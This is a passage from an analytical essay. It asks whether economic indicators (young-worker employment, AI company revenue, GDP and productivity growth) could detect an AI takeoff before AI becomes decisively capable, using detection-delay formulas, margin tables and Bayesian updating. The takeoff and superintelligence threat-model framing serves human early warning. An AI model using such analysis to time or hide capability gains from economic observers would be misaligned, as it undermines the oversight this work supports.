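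Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should help, since remote work affects both, but the results conflict. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger find that junior employment falls sharply at US firms that adopt AI compared with firms that don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard find similar age patterns in Denmark, but the changes are unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. Encouragement is a looser measure than adoption, because staff can use AI without being encouraged to.

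Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before AI tools were common, and that the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. AI is therefore a plausible partial cause, but the data do not show how much of the 19% it explains.

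The dashboard's October 2026 update makes the trend less clear. The table compares annual employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Group and period | Most exposed | Least exposed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, since November 2022 | −4.5% | 1.3% | 5.8 |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | 1.8 |
| Men, since November 2022 | −2.5% | 2.7% | 5.2 |
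| Men, past year | −3.1% | 1.1% | 4.2 |

Employment in the most exposed jobs has been falling slightly faster, but employment in the least exposed jobs has weakened more, especially for women, so the gap on this measure is still growing but more slowly than before. A generally worse job market for young people would explain the change better than AI accelerating. But the least exposed fifth accounted for only 6.4% of employment in the original sample, so its figures may be less reliable.

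The warning would be stronger if the gap spread to older workers. So far the lab sees only muted signs of a gap among workers up to age 34. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five people in cognitive jobs is unemployed by 2030, which would show up in ordinary monthly employment figures.

### Revenue of AI companies

AI companies' revenue is the most direct measure of how much customers are willing to pay for AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years. AI Futures Project expects this growth to slow soon, and its central estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year.

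Very fast revenue growth is easy to detect while the revenue is still small relative to GDP. Suppose the leading AI company earns $50 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, and its revenue grows sixfold annually. Revenue rises by $250 billion in the first year, or 0.8% of GDP, and by $1.5 trillion in the second, or 5%. Even rough figures would distinguish sixfold growth from a doubling within the first year, whereas a 0.8-point shift in GDP growth would take decades to detect.

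Revenue growth also gives a rough estimate of k, the factor by which AI's contribution to economic growth multiplies each year. If k were 6, that contribution would rise from 0.2 percentage points to one point in about eleven months. But k is probably lower than the growth factor for one company's revenue. The company may be taking customers from competitors, and some customers are paying for AI instead of other software or services, so output rises by less than the revenue does.

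In its forecasts of the Automated Coder, AI Futures Project relates the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^((future index − current index)/15)

Each 15-point rise in the index has so far accompanied a tenfold rise in revenue, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it develops the Automated Coder, and calculate when revenue will reach that amount. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a guess ten times too high makes the forecast about 1.3 years too late. That error is fairly small for a long-range forecast, but it could exceed the length of the entire takeoff. The project gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is clearer what speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder.

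This use of revenue doesn't depend on the economic lead, L. Revenue could be a sign that full automation is close even if the wider economy has not started to grow faster.

A developer's revenue may stall shortly before full automation, when the signal matters most, if the developer moves its chips from customers to research. Outsiders could mistake this for a slowdown in AI. Revenue can also rise without any improvement in AI, for instance when the company buys more chips and serves more customers. Data on how much computing power goes to customers would help, but companies are not obliged to publish it. Private companies can also choose when to disclose revenue, and their annualised figures may be one good month multiplied by twelve.

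### Combining the faster series

Using the three faster series together can reduce false alarms without missing many real changes. Suppose the series are independent, and each has a 20% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Any one series | 49% | 99% |
| At least two | 10% | 90% |
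| All three | 1% | 51% |

Requiring alarms from two of the three series halves the false alarms and detects more real changes than relying on any single series. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because two of the alarms could have the same cause. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, real yields go up and firms may hire fewer young people. Alarms from both payrolls and revenue are more convincing, since higher interest rates do not obviously raise spending on AI.

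The final table compares each indicator's delay with its specificity to AI. The specificity ratings are judgements based on the other causes discussed above.

| Indicator | Publication delay | Data needed to see a clear change | Specificity to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and labour productivity growth | About 4 to 5 weeks | 1 quarter for a 10-point shift, 14 for a 2-point shift | Low: recoveries and revisions |
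| Capital's share of income | About 5 weeks | Years at the current trend, perhaps a year in an extreme scenario | Low: the rise began before modern AI |
| Software and research share of assets | Months, with annual data | Several years | Low to medium: a long-running trend |
| Ten-year real interest rate | None | Days to see a move, much longer to identify its cause | Low: monetary policy and government borrowing |
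| Employment gap for young workers | About 6 weeks | About a year | Medium: remote work, education and the job market |
| AI company revenue | Weeks, on no fixed schedule | Months | High for the use of AI, low for the automation of AI research |

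## Which parameter values let the warning come first

Economic statistics give a warning in time if the detection delay, D, is shorter than T + L, the time from the start of the growth shift to decisive capability. Full automation of AI research could be hard to date even in hindsight, but an error in that date doesn't change the warning margin, M, because it leaves T + L the same. If an observer dates full automation six months too late, L comes out six months too long and T six months too short.

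### The smallest shift that shows up in time

A sudden, lasting shift of g points takes (2.487σ/g)² quarters to detect, where σ is the quarterly noise in growth, and the publication delay, P, comes on top. The warning arrives just as AI reaches decisive capability when:

T + L = (2.487σ/g)²/4 + P

Solving for g gives the break-even shift, g*:

g* = 2.487σ / √(4(T + L − P))

Times are in years, and σ and g are in percentage points. A shift of g* has an 80% chance of setting off the alarm before decisive capability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance increases with the size of the shift.

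The examples below set P at 0.12 years, or about six weeks. Productivity figures normally take five weeks, which leaves a week to run the test. With σ at 3, g* is about 4.0 points when T + L is one year, 2.7 when it is two years and 1.9 when it is four. Doubling the available time reduces the necessary shift by only about a third.

The formula treats growth data as a continuous stream, but they arrive in whole quarters. Allowing for this gives g* = 2.487σ/√N, where N is 4(T + L − P) rounded down to a whole number. When T + L is four months, 4 × (0.33 − 0.12) is about 0.85, so N is zero and the agencies do not publish a complete quarter of data in time, however large the shift. T + L has to be at least four and a half months for one quarter to count.

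The σ of 3 is only illustrative. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists quarterly US growth since 1947. The standard deviation of those figures, σ, is 2.3 percentage points for 1985 to 2019, and 1.5 for 2010 to 2019, a period without a recession. Extending the longer sample to the third quarter of 2025 raises σ to 4.2, but it returns to 2.3 without the two quarters of 2020 in which output fell at an annual rate of 28.0% and then rose at 34.9%.

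The table gives g* in percentage points after rounding to whole quarters.

| T + L | Quarters available | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.3 | σ = 3 | σ = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 9 months | 2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 2 years | 7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 years | 11 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 years | 15 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

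Someone watching GDP might reasonably use a noise level of 2.3. The 1.5 column is too optimistic for a wait of several years, because a recession could begin in that time. Noise levels can also change permanently. According to Economic Synopses (2003), the standard deviation of GDP growth fell from over 4 points to about 2 after 1984, and rapid automation of the economy might push it back up.

GDP has been less noisy than productivity, but a data-centre boom raises it directly, and it may not change at all when firms use AI to save labour. The calculations below keep σ at 3, which suits productivity and allows a little for an uncertain baseline.

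### A grid of margins

This table gives the warning margin in years for sudden shifts of different sizes. Negative numbers mean that the warning comes too late.

| T + L | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −13.6 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 9 months | −13.4 | −2.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | −13.1 | −2.6 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 years | −12.1 | −1.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
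| 4 years | −10.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 years | −8.1 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

For small shifts, the margin depends mostly on g. Raising g from 1 point to 2 brings the warning forward by ten and a half years, far more than any plausible change in T. Raising it from 5 points to 10 gains only six months. Above about 5 points, the margin depends nearly entirely on the length of the takeoff and the economic lead.

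For the warning to come first after a 1-point shift in growth, T + L must be more than 14 years. No central estimate of takeoff length comes close to that, so quarterly growth figures are practically useless as a warning if AI adds only a point to annual growth until the end.

### Three cases

The cases below use values from three of the takeoff models. All times are in years.

| Case | T | L | g | Quarters needed | D | M |
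|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Davidson's simulated output | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.87 | 5.1 |
| (b) Software explosion | 0.75 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.87 | −0.1 |
| (b) Software explosion | 0.75 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| (c) Slower takeoff | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 | 14.12 | −10.1 |
| (c) Slower takeoff | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3.62 | 0.4 |
| (c) Slower takeoff | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1.87 | 2.1 |

Case (a) measures time from the arrival of AI that can do every cognitive task, because Davidson's simulated path of world output does. Five years before that milestone, world output grows about 6 percentage points faster than it would without AI. The table rounds this down to 5 and places superintelligence a year after the milestone. The warning then comes about five years before superintelligence.

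That margin depends on firms adopting AI immediately, as they do in the simulation. Each year of adoption lag shortens the margin by a year, so a two-year lag leaves about three years and a five-year lag leaves about six weeks.

Later growth in the same simulation is so fast that the statistics could still give some warning after a moderate lag, even if everyone ignored the early signs. Two years before full cognitive automation, world output is growing about 30 percentage points faster than normal. With a two-year lag, that growth would begin at full automation, and one quarter of data would be enough to detect it with more than seven months left. This assumes that agencies could measure world output as quickly as American output, which they cannot.

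In case (b), AI takes nine months to go from full automation of AI research to decisive capability, and growth shifts on the day of full automation. In Forethought's model, three years' worth of AI progress takes nine months if software research runs at a constant eight times its recent pace. A 5-point shift would show up in the statistics about six weeks after decisive capability, and a 10-point shift about four and a half months before it.

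Small details could reverse the result for 5 points. Without rounding, the break-even formula gives a g* of 4.7 points, which would make the warning just early enough, but the observer has to wait for the end of the third quarter. If σ were 2.3, two quarters would be enough and the warning would come six weeks ahead.

The result for 10 points is also fragile. Quarterly growth compares average output in one quarter with average output in the quarter before. If output started growing 10 points faster on the first day of a quarter, that quarter's average would include only about half of the extra growth. The first quarterly figure would have roughly an even chance of setting off the alarm, and waiting for the second would cut the margin to about a month and a half.

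Setting L at zero may also be too optimistic, because in Forethought's scenario one developer uses the AI internally and sells nothing to the rest of the economy. A 10-point shift would give some warning only if it began no more than four and a half months after full automation. Forethought also gives about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months. If that much progress is decisive and L is zero, the quarterly figures cannot give warning in time.

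Case (c) allows three years for the takeoff and one for the lead. With σ at 3, the warning comes a decade too late for a 1-point shift, under five months early for a 2-point shift, and about two years early for a 3-point shift. Lower noise would help a great deal. With σ at 2.3, the warning for a 2-point shift would come more than a year and a half early. With σ at 1.5, a 1-point shift would leave as much time as a 2-point shift does with σ at 3.

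### Adding time to respond

If a response takes R years, the warning has to come R years before decisive capability. The break-even shift becomes:

g* = 2.487σ / √(4(T + L − P − R))

A reader can use the earlier tables by first subtracting R from T + L. For example, if four years are available and an international agreement takes two of them, g* is the two-year value of 2.8 points instead of the four-year value of 1.9.

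In case (c), the 2-point shift gives enough warning for a company that needs three months, but not for a government that needs six. The 3-point shift would give negotiators who need two years about six weeks to spare. In case (b), a six-month response comes too late for a shift of any size, because even the first published quarter leaves only four and a half months.

If T + L is less than about R + 0.37 years, the response comes too late even when the growth shift is large. Shortening R or slowing AI development would then help, but a better statistical test would not.

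### When the shift builds up gradually

A shift that builds up has to end much larger than a sudden one. Suppose it grows by s points every quarter. With N quarters of data, the smallest s that gives an 80% chance of an alarm is:

s* = 2.487σ / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6)

| T + L | Smallest rise each quarter | Size of the shift in the last usable quarter | Sudden shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
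| 2 years | 0.63 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 0.21 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

A forecast that AI will be adding 3 points to growth by the time it becomes decisive therefore does not correspond to the g = 3 column of the grid. If those 3 points built up evenly over two years, the observer would probably miss them.

AI's contribution might instead multiply each year. Suppose it starts at 0.2 points, full automation is three years away, and the takeoff then lasts nine months, so T + L is 3.75 years. The warning comes ten months too late if the contribution doubles each year, but about seven months early if it triples and sixteen months early if it grows fivefold. If full automation is only eighteen months away, the warning comes too late at all three growth rates, though by only six weeks with fivefold growth.

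### When another indicator moves first

Publishing the same figures sooner would help only a little. If P fell from six weeks to zero, g* for a T + L of one year would fall from 4.0 to 3.7 points. Finding a series in which AI's effect is larger relative to the noise would help much more.

Industry figures might be one such series. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) divide industries by how many of their tasks AI could affect. The highly exposed group is information, finance, and professional and business services. If these industries produced a third of output and accounted for all of a 2-point rise in the economy's growth, their own growth would rise by 6 points. Even if σ in the group were 5, the shift would take 5 quarters to detect instead of 14. In case (c), the margin would increase from under five months to more than two and a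 half years, or a little less if the industry figures came out later.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI. So far, they find that productivity has grown somewhat faster in exposed industries, but the pattern has been fairly consistent over time. The test has to look for a change in the gap, because a gap that existed before AI is not a growth shift. The test is also weak because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, and falling prices can distort the result.

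An indicator can also have a longer lead than output. Its margin is then:

margin = T + the indicator's own lead − the indicator's own detection delay

Soto and colleagues arrange their indicators in the order that new general-purpose technologies have tended to follow. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt the technology, and productivity and employment change last. The US government's fortnightly survey of AI use by firms measures adoption, in the middle of that sequence. In case (b), a surge in adoption that began six months before the growth shift and took three months to recognise would give a margin of a year, while the 5-point shift itself would show up too late.

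The earlier an indicator comes in the sequence, the less certain it is that a takeoff will follow. Adoption could surge while output barely changed, since surveys suggest many firms use AI only lightly. Memory-chip prices come even earlier. Soto and colleagues use South Korean export prices as a guide to the cost of running AI, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip. Cheaper memory would make AI more competitive with labour, but it could also mean demand for AI had collapsed.

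A better statistical method can shorten the detection delay without any new indicator of AI. In the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), Kahn and Rich's model of productivity, pay and consumption detected both the acceleration of the 1990s and the slowdown of 2005 within about two years. Its two growth regimes are 1.7 percentage points apart, a shift that the simple formula would need 20 quarters to detect. The model might therefore reduce the break-even T + L for such a shift from about five years to about two. Most of its false alarms have come around recessions and other turning points.

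### When fast takeoffs are also the quiet ones

The calculations so far treat T, L and g as independent, but they are probably related. According to Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a faster takeoff makes AI less likely to transform the world before it becomes an existential danger. If AI improves very quickly, firms have less time to adopt each generation, and a developer has more reason to keep its chips for research.

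The example below takes its probabilities from Lifland's own judgement of the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, published by AI Futures Project: 30% under one year, 30% between one and three, and 40% longer. Using them for T overstates T, which favors the warning, because T excludes the first part of that interval. The values of T and L within each group are invented, and L averages six months in both versions.

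| Takeoff | Probability | T | T + L if L is always 0.5 | T + L if fast takeoffs have less lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 40% | 5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

With a constant lead, a 5-point shift has a positive margin in all three groups. If the lead is shorter in fast takeoffs, the margin is positive only in the medium and slow groups, which have a combined probability of 70%. A 10-point shift does not make the margin positive in the fast group, because in a fast takeoff the economy starts to respond only as AI becomes decisive.

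The correlation doesn't change the results for small shifts. With or without it, the margin is positive in 70% of cases for a 3-point shift and 40% for a 2-point shift, because shifts this small were already detected too slowly to give warning in a short takeoff. The correlation therefore removes exactly the cases in which a large shift would have been detected soon enough to give warning in a short takeoff.

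A link between T and g also lowers the probability of a positive margin. Suppose L is always six months, but the growth shift is 1 point in a fast takeoff, 5 in a medium one and 8 in a slow one. The average shift is still 5 points, but the probability again drops from 100% to 70%. Entering average values in the formula would not reveal this drop.

### What a quiet economy implies

An observer who sees no alarm has also learned something. Let p be the probability the observer gave to a takeoff being under way, q₁ the chance of no alarm during a takeoff, and q₀ the chance of no alarm otherwise. Then:

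new probability = p × q₁ / (p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀)

If p is 10%, q₁ is 0.8 and q₀ is 0.95, the new probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855), or 8.6%. The lack of an alarm hardly changes the observer's estimate because an alarm was unlikely either way. A q₁ of 0.8 is about right for a 1-point shift that began six quarters ago.

The absence of a visible shift in the statistics is more informative when the takeoff should already have caused a large one. The next table starts from 10% in each case and uses one year of complete data.

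| Effect of the takeoff on growth over the past year | Chance of no alarm | New probability of a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 95% | 10.0% |
| 1 point | 84% | 8.9% |
| 2 points | 62% | 6.8% |
| 3 points | 36% | 4.1% |
| 5 points | 5% | 0.5% |

Normal growth figures are therefore strong evidence against a takeoff only if one expects that a takeoff would already have raised growth by several percentage points for about a year. That assumption fits Erdil and Barnett's view fairly well, since they expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it fully automates research. It does not fit Forethought's scenario, because the crucial work there happens inside one company.

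Most people are unsure which view is right. Suppose the observer thinks that half of all takeoffs would have added 5 percentage points to growth over the past year, and the other half would have added nothing yet. A year without an alarm then lowers the probability of a takeoff from 10% to 5.5%. But about 95% of that 5.5% comes from takeoffs that have not yet affected output, and GDP will give little or no warning of those.

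Later quiet quarters are weaker evidence against a takeoff than they appear. An observer who applied a q₁ of 0.8 afresh each quarter would reduce a 10% probability of takeoff to about 2% after ten quarters. That would be justified only if each quarter gave an independent chance of exposing the takeoff. But a takeoff confined to one company's data centres would be as invisible in the tenth quarter as in the first.

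An alarm would change the probabilities more. With the same 0.8 and 0.95, it would raise a 10% probability of a takeoff to 31%, since an alarm is four times as likely during a takeoff as otherwise. If the takeoff would have added 5 points for a year, the probability would rise to 68%. Both figures assume that false alarms are rare, but recoveries from recessions can make them common.

Neither GDP growth nor labour productivity growth triggered an alarm in late 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth in a single quarter would have to reach 6.2% to trigger an alarm, with the 2010–2019 average of 2.4% as the baseline and σ at 2.3. Labour productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Its one-year average growth would have to reach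 about 4.0%, with the earlier trend of 1.5% as the baseline and σ at 3.

The size of the figure is informative, not just whether it set off an alarm. A one-year average has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a reading 0.6 points above trend is about as likely with a 1-point shift as with no shift. It would raise a 10% belief in a 1-point shift only to 10.4%. If growth had shifted by 5 points, the same reading would be almost 3 standard deviations too low, so a 10% belief in a 5-point shift would fall to about 0.2%. In late 2026, the productivity data were good evidence that AI had not already caused explosive growth, but almost no evidence about whether it had a small effect.

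Even that reading depends on the baseline and on figures that are still subject to revision. In August 2026, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) showed quarterly productivity growth of 5.2%, 1.6%, 0.8% and 1.4% for the four quarters to mid-2026. The Tribune reports that the last figure had become 2.1% by November. A revision of that size hardly affects the case against a 5-point shift, but it is larger than the difference the observer would be trying to interpret when looking for a 1-point shift.

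Revisions can also show later that a quiet period had already ended. In August 2024, the Cleveland Fed's model still placed productivity on its low-growth path. That autumn, statisticians raised their estimate of productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and their estimates for pay and consumption by more. With the revised data, the model's probability of high growth rose to 41%, and the increase now began in early 2023. The Cleveland Fed thought AI was unlikely to have contributed much by then, so even a confirmed rise in the trend would not have been a sign of takeoff.

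### Common errors

People often combine figures with mismatched endpoints. In Davidson's model, the median takeoff of about three years runs from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The five-year lead also ends at full cognitive automation, so it already includes those three years. Using them as T in case (a) and then adding the lead counts them twice, which gives a total of eight years instead of six and a margin of seven years instead of five. Marking the start of the growth shift, full automation and decisive capability on one timeline prevents this mistake.

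Most of the detection delay is spent waiting for later growth figures, as Goto and colleagues found. The publication delay, P, is short because GDP figures come out a month after the quarter ends. For the 2-point shift in case (c), counting only P gives a margin of almost four years, but the real margin is under five months.

Another error is to treat a model's output path as observed data. Davidson's table pairs world growth of 3% with a date ten years before full cognitive automation, but growth of 3% today means that a decade remains only if firms adopt AI as soon as it is ready. Each year of adoption lag shortens the remaining time by a year. With a four-year lag, today's growth reflects the AI of four years ago, so full automation is only six years away.

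At present, the most likely mistake is to treat investment spending as evidence of automation. In the third quarter of 2026, US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and business investment as a whole at 12.7%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). These figures measure what companies spend in the hope that AI will be useful. If such equipment made up 2% of GDP, growth of 37.4% would add about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports, or about 0.3 points after subtracting them if 60% of the equipment came from abroad.

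Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes a large contribution to growth from AI investment, but imports offset much of it. Growth rose from 2.2% in the previous quarter to 3.4%, mainly because of inventories (goods that firms had produced but not sold) rather than AI.

An observer can avoid this error by subtracting AI investment's net contribution from GDP growth before looking for a shift. Soto and colleagues estimate that contribution by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade. It was substantial from 2025 to early 2026 but varied a lot from quarter to quarter. The estimate is rough because the official categories also include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence up to July 2026 fits an AI infrastructure build-out better than the start of widespread worker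 displacement.

Watching productivity instead removes some of the problem, but productivity can rise for a while when firms use their staff and equipment more intensively. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the recent American boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how fully firms use their capacity. CSIS recommends looking at output and productivity together. During the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5% a year. In the third quarter of 2026, business sector output grew at a 3.7% rate while hours barely rose, so productivity growth was high even though output growth was well below the 1990s pace.
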